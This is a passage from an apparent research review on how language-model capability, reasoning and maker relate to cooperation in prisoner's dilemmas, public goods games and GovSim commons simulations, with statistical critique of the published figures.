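*r*(*xy*·*z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) · *r*(*yz*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²)]

where *r*(*xy*) is the ordinary correlation between *x* and *y*, and so on. Suppose that *r*(*xy*) is 0.6, *r*(*xz*) is 0.8 and *r*(*yz*) is 0.7. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. Nearly all of the original relation has gone.

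Controlling for general capability can be a correction or a mistake, depending on how capability relates to the fishery and donor-game scores. If capability is a common cause of both scores, controlling for it corrects an error. In that case, the correlation of 0.6 between the scores was poor evidence of a shared willingness to cooperate, because capability accounts for almost all of it.

Now let *x* be general capability, *y* the fishery score and *z* the result of an arithmetic test, with the same three correlations. If capability improves arithmetic and better arithmetic helps the fishery survive, controlling for arithmetic removes a real effect of capability. The adjusted correlation of 0.09 measures only the link between capability and survival that doesn't go through arithmetic, so it doesn't show that greater capability fails to help fisheries survive. That remaining link is the relevant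 one for anyone trying to detect disposition. But researchers can't use the formula to determine which of the two situations applies. They have to know, or find out by experiment, which variables affect which.

If the definition of cooperation includes competence, controlling for capability removes part of what the score is supposed to measure. A researcher interested in the disposition to cooperate would do better to change the score itself, as Ren and colleagues recommend for calibration, than to adjust it statistically afterwards.

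A partial correlation also adjusts for *z* only as well as *z* is measured. Wang and colleagues caution that their adjusted results control only for MMLU and GPQA. If planning skill varies independently of knowledge, its effect remains in the adjusted result. So if a cooperation score still rises with capability after an adjustment for arithmetic, the rise could reflect better planning or negotiation rather than a greater willingness to cooperate.

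Calculating the same result in steps makes it easier to control for several things at once. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a study of how easily researchers can steer a model's behaviour, fits one linear regression that predicts *x* from the control variables and another that predicts *y*. It then correlates the residuals, the parts of *x* and *y* that the regressions do not predict. For a rank version, the study first converts the variables to ranks. The controls can be categories, such as which dataset a result came from. In the six-model example, controlling for the maker this way amounts to subtracting each maker's averages, which changes the correlation from 0.69 to −1.

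Each control variable removes a degree of freedom, which reduces precision more in small samples. With one control variable, the standard error of Fisher's *z* rises to 1/√(*n* − 4). For eight models, a partial correlation of 0.09 would have a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.79.

Wang and colleagues faced this limit with about 20 models. After they controlled for knowledge, none of three safety scores correlated significantly with success at the retail tasks, and the largest correlation was 0.23. But they estimate that a sample of that size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they may have missed moderate ones. They found an adjusted correlation of 0.72 between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. Treating the 19 models as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.89. When the researchers kept each maker's models together in resampling,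 instead of resampling models individually, the interval widened to 0.17 to 0.97.

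## Games in which stronger models cooperate less or the maker matters more

Results from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games often differ from those of the shared fishery game that led to the claim that stronger models cooperate more. In some prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, models that reason at length cooperated less than models that answer directly. In others, the differences between makers were as striking as those between strong and weak models.

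### Reasoning models in one-shot games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game played once. Each player either keeps its whole endowment or gives it all to a shared fund, which is doubled and split equally among all four.

GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it work through intermediate questions first (chain-of-thought prompting), its contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. Having the model reconsider its first answer lowered the rate by 57.7%. GPT-4o wrote the intermediate questions itself, and in one published example the last step was to ensure its own interest, so part of the fall may come from questions that steered the model towards its own payoff rather than from reasoning itself.

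Li and Shirado next compared models from four makers, with and without extended reasoning. Each model played every game 100 times. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | Yes | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3% | 2% |
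| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Yes | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all four pairs, but the size of the difference varied widely. Cooperation fell sharply in the OpenAI and Google pairs. It hardly changed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is the cleanest comparison because only the thinking setting differs. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning. Whether a model reasons at length therefore doesn't determine whether it cooperates.

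The models also played a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Every reasoning version gave away less than its non-reasoning counterpart, including Claude's, which gave an average of 32% rather than 41%. Results for punishment were less consistent. When models could pay to punish a player who had treated someone else badly, GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

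### Repeated play in mixed groups

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play ten rounds of the public goods game. They tested all five possible mixes of GPT-4o and o1, running each mix 100 times. They told the agents in the prompt that future interactions were uncertain, but not that the game would continue.

Groups of only GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, the GPT-4o agents began by contributing 95% of the time and the o1 agents 20%. The o1 agents then contributed more and the GPT-4o agents less, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50%.

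In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents because they benefited from contributions they didn't match. Ranking agents by earnings within each group would therefore favour o1, even though groups with more o1 agents earned less.

The all-o1 groups also earned little for themselves, so o1's behaviour was not simply successful selfishness. The prompt may explain part of this, since an agent that doesn't know the game will continue has some reason to treat each round as the last. Jung and colleagues found that a short reminder to maximise total payoff across rounds made several reasoning models more willing to return cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those models could evidently reciprocate, but did so less without the reminder.

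### Public goods with a choice of institution

David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of a model a more complicated public goods game, based on an experiment with people. In each of 15 rounds, every agent receives 20 tokens, chooses between two institutions, and then decides how much to pay into its institution's fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the institution's members.

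Members of the sanctioning institution get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the recipient. Members of the other institution cannot reward or punish. If all seven agents join the same institution, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if everyone free-rides.

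The prompts describe the rules without giving agents a goal. In the table, free riders are agents who contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning institution | Free riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.07 |
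| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.83 |

All four conventional models contributed more than any reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B matched the people in the original experiment, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average. To enforce contributions, every model mostly used rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded.

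The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is weaker than the ranking suggests. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, and the figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini rest on one run each. The three o3-mini settings give the most direct test of more reasoning. Contributions rose with effort, from 9.28 to 12.57 tokens, but payoffs fell from 43.71 to 36.95. Whether extra effort made o3-mini more or less cooperative therefore depends on whether cooperation is measured by contributions or payoffs.

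At high effort, o3-mini's agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains much of this, because each token spent on it reduces the group's total earnings by four. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished and had the highest payoff, although they contributed five tokens fewer than Llama's.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also classified the agents' stated reasons. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among agents in groups where cooperation grew than in groups where it collapsed. The defectors more often cited equilibrium strategies and the advantages of free-riding. These explanations may be rationalisations, but they fit the view that the reasoning models treated the game as a problem of maximising their own payoff.

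### Newer models, contracts and mediators

By 2026, newer models were defecting in one-shot dilemmas even without extended reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), a small Qwen3 model without extended reasoning, and GPT-4o. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other. The newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

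Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points, so defecting in a one-shot dilemma was the correct way to follow the instruction. Any cooperative disposition the models may have had was too weak to override it, but these results can't show that the newer models are less cooperative without a selfish goal.

The researchers then added mechanisms that can give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing, illustrates two of these mechanisms.

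- **Contract.** Suppose the players agree that a defector must pay 2 units to a partner who cooperated. Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1.
- **Mediator.** Suppose a program cooperates for both players if both hand over their decision, and otherwise defects for whoever did. Handing over the decision is never worse than defecting, and is better if the partner does the same.

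The agents themselves proposed and voted on contracts and mediators. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Changing partners, with a longer chain of past interactions | 0.227 | Not calculated |
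| Changing partners, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Repetition worked much less well when partners changed, even though agents could see a record of each new partner's past moves. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, at least when the record goes beyond the partner's own moves. In practice, however, results were worse with the longer record. Contrary to indirect reciprocity, agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

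Changing partners doesn't always have this effect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models either stayed highly cooperative or cooperated more when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%.

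In Tewolde and colleagues' study, GPT-4o cooperated most when there was no mechanism and earned the least, −0.132, because the other models exploited it. It again earned the least, 0.243, when a mediator reversed the incentives so that a selfish player should hand over its decision. Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini earned between 0.760 and 0.868 with the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but then chose at random to remain unpredictable. Its cooperation in the one-shot games is therefore poor evidence of goodwill.

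### Differences between makers

Affonso's single-author preprint covers 25 models from seven makers, and most of its games have two players. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are averages over ten cooperation games, including three public goods games and a commons game, although the opening chart labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates.

Affonso contrasts this range with much smaller differences in strategic skill. Scores for coordinating with a partner ran from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for reasoning several steps ahead ran from 0.54 to 0.90. These scores are evidence against the idea that GPT-5 Nano defects because it can't follow the games. They are weaker evidence about general capability, because Affonso did not correlate cooperation with any capability benchmark, and simple games may not separate strong models from moderately strong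 ones.

The paper's central claim is that a model's maker predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation do. The supplement gives only averages and ranges for each maker, with no regression to support the claim. Affonso explains that most makers have too few models for formal tests, and three have only one model.

By a rough calculation from the published rates, the maker accounts for about 40% of the variance across the 25 models, but randomly assigning the models to the seven makers, each keeping its actual number of models, would account for 25% on average. Dividing the models into Affonso's nine frontier models and the other sixteen, which are mostly cheaper, accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% expected by chance. On these figures, the maker has no clear advantage over size as a predictor.

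The apparent effect of size may also reflect differences in the models' opponents. Affonso ran the frontier models only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The sixteen other models also played one another, and many of those opponents usually defected. A model that responds in kind would look less cooperative against them.

Among Anthropic's models, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's small model, cooperated 39% and 40% of the time, while four larger Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. But Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and the standard Haiku's in only 50%. After an opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time and Haiku 68.5%. After an opponent defected, both cooperated about 5% of the time.

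If Opus had faced the same mix of moves as Haiku and responded at those rates, its lead from the second round on would shrink from about 32 percentage points to 12. This correction is probably too large, since some opponents cooperated with Opus because it had cooperated with them. The larger Claude models still seem more cooperative, but by less than the headline figures show.

Extended reasoning made little difference in Affonso's repeated games. Haiku cooperated at almost the same rate with thinking on and off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with thinking on, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its conventional one. R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time in these games, but never in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game.

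The comparisons between generations are fairer, because the small OpenAI and Google models all played under the same conditions. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Its smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Affonso's fall from 50.3% to 1.5% compares a Mini with a Nano, but the decline is also large within each size.

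Newer models are generally more capable, so cooperation decreased as capability increased in one company's small models and did the opposite in the other's. Pooling the two companies' results would hide this difference. The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

Differences between makers may also depend on the task. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Neutral strategies from all four models cooperated with other neutral strategies at least 88% of the time. When both sides were aggressive, Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies cooperated 41% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini's less than 1%.

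Individual models also cooperate more in some games than in others. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model in the game with sanctioning institutions, but cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games. In those games, it cooperated more often after an opponent had defected than after one had cooperated, which is hard to explain as either kindness or self-interest.

### Cooperation in the last round

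Affonso's games usually lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number, so a selfish agent should defect in the tenth. The table shows how often several models cooperated in the first and the last two rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
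| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

According to Affonso, people in comparable experiments cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often than that, and no less often than in the ninth round. Most of its last-round defections were probably retaliation, since it rarely cooperated after an opponent had defected.

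GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round nearly as abruptly as Gemini 3 Pro, although it isn't a reasoning model, so a model doesn't need extended reasoning to stop cooperating once retaliation is no longer possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in the last round, while its successor's did not change, so the maker alone doesn't determine last-round cooperation, even among Anthropic's larger models.

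These figures come from 56 to 90 games per large model, all against fixed strategies. The difference between 57% and zero is too large to be chance. The paper's experiments don't show whether these models would behave the same way towards each other.

### Why calculation favours restraint in some games and defection in others

The fishery results and the one-shot results are compatible because the games reward different behaviour. A selfish agent that works through the payoffs of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma correctly will defect, but a careless one may cooperate by mistake. If better models make fewer such mistakes, they will cooperate less than weaker models, even if their motives are the same.

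In the fishery of Piatti and colleagues, the same selfish agent has good reason to limit its catch. When Luke takes 20 tons once and all other catches are 10, the fish run out in the fourth month. He can expect a total of about 44 tons, compared with 120 if he had taken 10 a month like everyone else.

Luke gains from overfishing if the others cut their catches to let the lake recover. But an agent that ignores the future will overfish whether or not the others cut back. Planning ahead lets an agent see the danger, so better calculation tends to raise the survival rate. The table shows how a selfish but competent agent would act in the games above.

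| Game | What a selfish, competent agent does | Effect of better calculation on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game | Defects | Lowers it |
| Repeated game with a known last round, against partners who reciprocate | Cooperates at first, then defects at the end | Raises it early and lowers it at the end |
| Renewable commons with no announced end | Limits its catch if overfishing would ruin the stock | Raises it |
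| Prisoner's dilemma with a suitable contract | Accepts the contract and cooperates | Raises it |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) directly varied the reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by telling nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0 to 100%. A player who expects its partner to make the same choice is choosing between joint cooperation and joint defection, so cooperating is better. Six of the models, including versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose largely at random at every similarity level.

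Non-reasoning models sometimes fail to cooperate even when cooperating is in their own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. The non-reasoning models cooperated only about 60% of the time, which strategic selfishness can hardly explain in such a game.

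Incentives don't explain all of the cooperation in these games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking cooperated 96% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round, where a selfish agent would have stopped. Either result is hard to explain as better calculation of the model's own payoff. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but none of these studies varied the training, so they can't identify which part of it was responsible.

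Reasoning can also lead a model to see a conflict where none exists. Yadav and colleagues gave agents a task in which sharing information cost nothing, but OpenAI's o3 described information as a bargaining chip, and its reasoning contained 373 uses of words such as "leverage" and "negotiate". GPT-4.1-mini showed explicit signs of withholding in only 0.3% of its reasoning, but its groups also did badly because the agents weren't competent enough at the task.

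## Planning, arithmetic and negotiation as the explanation

The case for reading survival scores as a measure of competence, and not of goodwill, runs as follows.

1. A selfish agent that plans ahead has reason to limit its harvest.
2. To do so, it must work out the sustainability threshold and predict what the others will take.
3. Weaker models fail at this, and stronger ones succeed.
4. Survival rates can therefore rise with general capability even if no model becomes more willing to cooperate.

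In further GovSim experiments that bear on this argument, Piatti and colleagues tested the models' arithmetic separately, added a hint about the safe harvest to the prompt, and removed the agents' group chat.

### A selfish planner's case for restraint

Suppose that Luke's four neighbours each take 10 tons a month from a full lake, whatever he does. Luke can also take 10 tons a month, or he can take all 60 tons that they leave and end the fishery. Let *γ* be the value he puts on a ton next month compared with a ton now. If the fishing has no fixed end, steady catches are worth

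10 + 10*γ* + 10*γ*² + … = 10/(1 − *γ*)

This exceeds 60 when *γ* is above 5/6, so even a selfish Luke will leave the fish alone if he values next month's catch at more than about 83% of this month's. GovSim gives agents the goal of long-run income, which encourages them to give more weight to future catches.

Small excesses also deplete the lake. If Luke takes 11 tons once and everyone otherwise keeps taking 10, the stock falls to 98 tons, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and the group empties the lake in the seventh month. Luke ends up with about 68 tons, compared with 120 over a full year of steady fishing.

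But Luke's best choice depends on his neighbours. If they cut their own catches to keep the lake full, he can take 20 tons every month and collect 240 in a year. If they are about to take 20 tons each, he loses by holding back. If he takes only 10 tons in the first month, the 10 tons he leaves double to 20, and he can expect about 4 of those when everyone asks for 20 again. He finishes with 14 tons instead of 20. Restraint therefore serves Luke's own interest only if he expects the others to hold back too, but not to cut their catches further to make up for his.

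*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, uses two benchmarks. One is a planner who manages the supply for the whole group. The other is a set of non-cooperative users, whose consumption depends on how much they value later service, so selfishness alone doesn't determine how much they take.

The argument's second step is too strong, because an agent can keep the lake from collapsing without calculating anything. It is enough for agents to underfish habitually, as GPT-4o does, or for each to take a steady 10 tons from a full lake. Agents need to calculate the threshold mainly to catch a lot safely or to rescue a depleted lake.

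### Four tests of separate skills

To find out which skills success depends on, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems, with versions for the fishery, the pasture and the polluted river. Each problem gives the rules and the current stock, which varies from 10 to 100, followed by one question. For example, if the lake holds 80 tons and each agent catches 10, the stock next month will be 60. The most each agent can safely catch from the same lake is 8 tons.

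The researchers then compared each model's accuracy with its average survival time in the simulation. They reported *R*², which normally measures how much of the variation in one quantity can be explained by a straight-line relation with another.

| Skill | Question in the fishery version | Published *R*² | Recalculated *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the dynamics | How many tons will there be next month if each agent catches a given amount? | 0.69 | 0.42 |
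| Choosing a sustainable harvest alone | How many tons would you catch this month? | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Computing the threshold, with equal catches stated | If all catch the same, what is the most each can catch without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Computing the threshold, with no such statement | What is the most each can catch without shrinking the stock? | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The last column comes from an ordinary regression on the 15 models with complete results in the paper's tables. The published values are higher, and forcing the regression line through zero reproduces all four of them. This method compares errors against a survival time of zero instead of the average survival time, which makes the fit look better because no model lasted less than a month. The paper's introduction also gives a correlation of 0.83 for the last skill, whose square is 0.69.

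The corrected figures still show a clear relation between skill and survival, but the slope depends mostly on four of the 15 models, because the other eleven lasted less than two months on average. Excluding Llama-3-70B, which computed the threshold almost perfectly but always failed, would raise the *R*² for the third skill from 0.55 to about 0.84.

The question about how much the model would catch is the best predictor of survival, but it is a poor measure of competence because the answer is a choice. A model may name a large catch because it can't work out the safe amount, doesn't attempt to, or disregards it. The close match with survival is also unsurprising, since agents face nearly the same question in the first month of the simulation.

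Even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. Piatti and colleagues take this as a sign that agents need conversation to arrive at sustainable norms. Another possible explanation is that the stock varied. The safe catch appears to be one agent's share, or a tenth of the stock, so an agent that always caught 10 tons would fail at almost every stock below 100 tons, even though five such agents would sustain a full lake indefinitely.

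Piatti and colleagues describe the fourth skill as forming beliefs about the other agents, but they test it with a question about what "each fisherman" can catch. A model can answer by dividing the group's limit by five, without predicting whether Kate will keep a promise or Luke will overfish. The tests thus give little evidence about how well models forecast other agents' behavior, although a selfish planner's decision depends on such forecasts.

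All four skills may also rise with general capability, which would then be a confounder. Any other ability that improves from weak models to strong ones, such as following long instructions, might predict survival just as well. Only an experiment that changes one skill while keeping the same model can show that the skill affects survival.

### The universalization prompt

In one such experiment, Piatti and colleagues gave the agents the safe amount to take. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The program filled in that amount, which is 10 tons each for a full lake. The warning applies universalization, an idea associated with Immanuel Kant, in which an action is judged by asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

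Average survival rose by four months, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. These averages exclude Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers did not run because of its cost, and two cases where survival was already at its maximum. The table shows how many months the resource lasted for some of the models, without and with the added sentence. The second column gives each model's accuracy at computing the threshold when the question states that all catches are equal, averaged over the three scenarios.

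| Model | Threshold accuracy | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 98% | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 55% | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 15% | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12% | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

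Claude 3 Haiku fits the competence explanation well. It never computed the pasture's threshold correctly, but when the prompt supplied the number, its agents kept the grass alive for more than ten months on average. Llama-3-70B fits less well, because it could already compute the threshold in all three scenarios, yet giving it the number still saved its fishery and its river, perhaps by reminding its agents of the limit at the right moment. In the pasture, the number made no difference.

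Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment in the fishery with the same wording. GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one, while two Llama-2 models again failed in the first month. With the sentence, GPT-4o-mini's agents caught equal shares of 120 tons each, as they would by taking exactly 10 tons every month. They may have reasoned about what would happen if everyone overfished, or just copied the number.

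The original sentence states the safe amount, warns of a consequence, and prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike. It doesn't mention fairness or duty, so it would be just as useful to a selfish planner as to a considerate one. The four extra months therefore show that a little help can make a large difference, but they don't show whether the agents lacked arithmetic or moral reasoning.

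### A control for the universalization prompt

An experiment could separate the number from the invitation by giving each to some groups without the other.

| Added text | Gives the safe amount | Invites the agent to imagine everyone acting alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| "The lake can replace 50 tons this month." | Yes | No |
| "What would happen if all five of you caught the same amount as you?" | No | Yes |
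| Both sentences | Yes | Yes |

Another group could see the number 10 in an irrelevant remark, such as the age of a boat, to test whether models simply copy it. If the sentence about 50 tons worked as well as the sentence and the question together, most of the improvement would come from the arithmetic. If the question alone worked, imagining everyone acting alike would be enough for models that can do the rest themselves.

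The question would be most informative for a model like Llama-3-70B, which can compute the threshold. If Claude 3 Haiku still failed after reading it, it might have considered everyone's catches but gotten the sum wrong.

No one seems to have published this control. Curvo and colleagues kept the original wording, so their results confirm the effect but don't explain it. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination among language-model agents, removes the hint from GovSim but also removes the group chat. A comparison with the original game therefore couldn't separate the effects of those two changes, or the effects of the hint's different parts.

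### Removing the group chat

The competence explanation also includes negotiation, which the arithmetic tests don't measure. Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim without conversation for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. They report that agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since over-usage in the detailed results averages about 24% with conversation and 45% without it.

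The effect on survival is much weaker. The table averages the four models' results.

| Scenario | Months survived, with chat | Months survived, no chat | Over-usage, with chat | Over-usage, no chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 10.1 | 11.2 | 12% | 27% |
| Pasture | 5.5 | 3.4 | 32% | 59% |
| Pollution | 4.9 | 3.0 | 27% | 49% |

Overall, groups without conversation lasted about one month less, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109). In the fishery they lasted slightly longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish in every run with or without conversation, so they evidently didn't need to negotiate. In the pollution scenario, removing conversation reduced GPT-4o's survival from 9.2 months to 2.4, while Claude 3 Opus's survival rose from 1 month to 3.8.

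Piatti and colleagues say communication is critical to cooperation. Their over-usage results support this, but over-usage is GovSim's least reliable metric, and the survival times provide only limited support.

The researchers also had GPT-4-turbo classify the agents' remarks. It labelled 54% as negotiation, which included persuasion, disagreement and attempts to reach a consensus, 45% as sharing information or proposing solutions, and only 1% as excuses or punishments. These shares are approximate, because a researcher who checked 100 remarks agreed with the finer categories 72% of the time.

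In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the threshold. Some were more careful than necessary. After a group caught 49 tons from a full lake in one month, one agent proposed a joint limit of 40, although the lake could replace 50. Agents that had taken far more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of bargaining for a larger share.

The comparison shows what happens when the same models can no longer talk. It doesn't show that stronger models negotiate better, which the competence explanation requires. Conversation can also help in ways that have little to do with bargaining skill. An agent that has computed the limit can tell the rest, and a promise can reassure agents who are willing to hold back but afraid of being exploited.

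Replacing a single speaker would test negotiating skill better. The mixed groups of Curvo and colleagues come closer to this, but the DeepSeek-V3 agents that persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agents also fished more carefully from the start, so persuasion alone doesn't explain their better results.

### Knowing the limit without keeping to it

One objection to the competence explanation is that an agent can know the limit and still exceed it. Llama-3-70B computed the fishery's threshold correctly in every problem that specified equal catches. But when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time.

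Claude 3 Opus computed the threshold correctly at least 94% of the time in both the pasture and the river pollution scenarios, whether or not the question stated that catches were equal. Poor arithmetic therefore can't explain why its agents usually sustained the pasture but never the river.

These failures may reflect poor planning rather than unwillingness to cooperate. Llama-3-70B could find the limit when asked, but it predicted the next month's fish stock correctly in only 16% of problems, so it may not have foreseen what a large catch would do. Selfishness doesn't explain the failure either, since emptying the lake at once is a bad way to maximise long-run income.

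*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of groups in which some agents have power over others, cites related evidence on planning. In repeated commons games, agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained the resource better than short-sighted agents did. Agents seem to need to use what they know about the future when they choose, and an arithmetic test doesn't measure whether they will.

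Agents deciding as a group can also know of a solution and not choose it. Rehm found that agents facing collapse wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted down most of these laws. The agents could evidently design a solution, but they may have rejected it for moral as well as practical reasons.

### Changing the agents' goals and relationships

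If competence fully determined survival, changing an agent's goals or its view of the others would make no difference as long as the model stayed the same. Piatti and colleagues tested this with a greedy newcomer, using GPT-4o for every agent. Four agents managed the fishery for three months before the newcomer joined. The researchers prompted it to make money, to break rules if necessary and not to care whether any fish remained.

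The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The fishery still lasted twelve months in every run, but the pasture and the river always collapsed. In one successful run, the newcomer began with a large harvest, then cut back after talking to the others.

The newcomer ran on the same model as its neighbours and had the same arithmetic ability, so its different goal probably caused much of the damage. The selfish-planner argument also predicts this, because an agent that places no value on the future has no reason to save fish. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Piatti and colleagues also told the four original agents that they cared about their village.

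*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* changes how agents regard one another and leaves their goal alone. Groups of three agents, all running on the same model, played the fishery with unchanged rules. Each prompt gave every pair of agents a score of 1 or −1 for one kind of relationship:

- **Attitude** is how warmly or coldly an agent regards the other.
- **Trust** is how far it believes what the other tells it.
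- **Influence** is how readily it follows the other's proposals.

The prompt also told agents to consider these relationships in all their decisions. The researchers combined GovSim's five metrics into a score out of 100, with most of the weight on survival and over-usage. The table gives the score when all relationships were positive minus the score when all were negative, from five runs of each.

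| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
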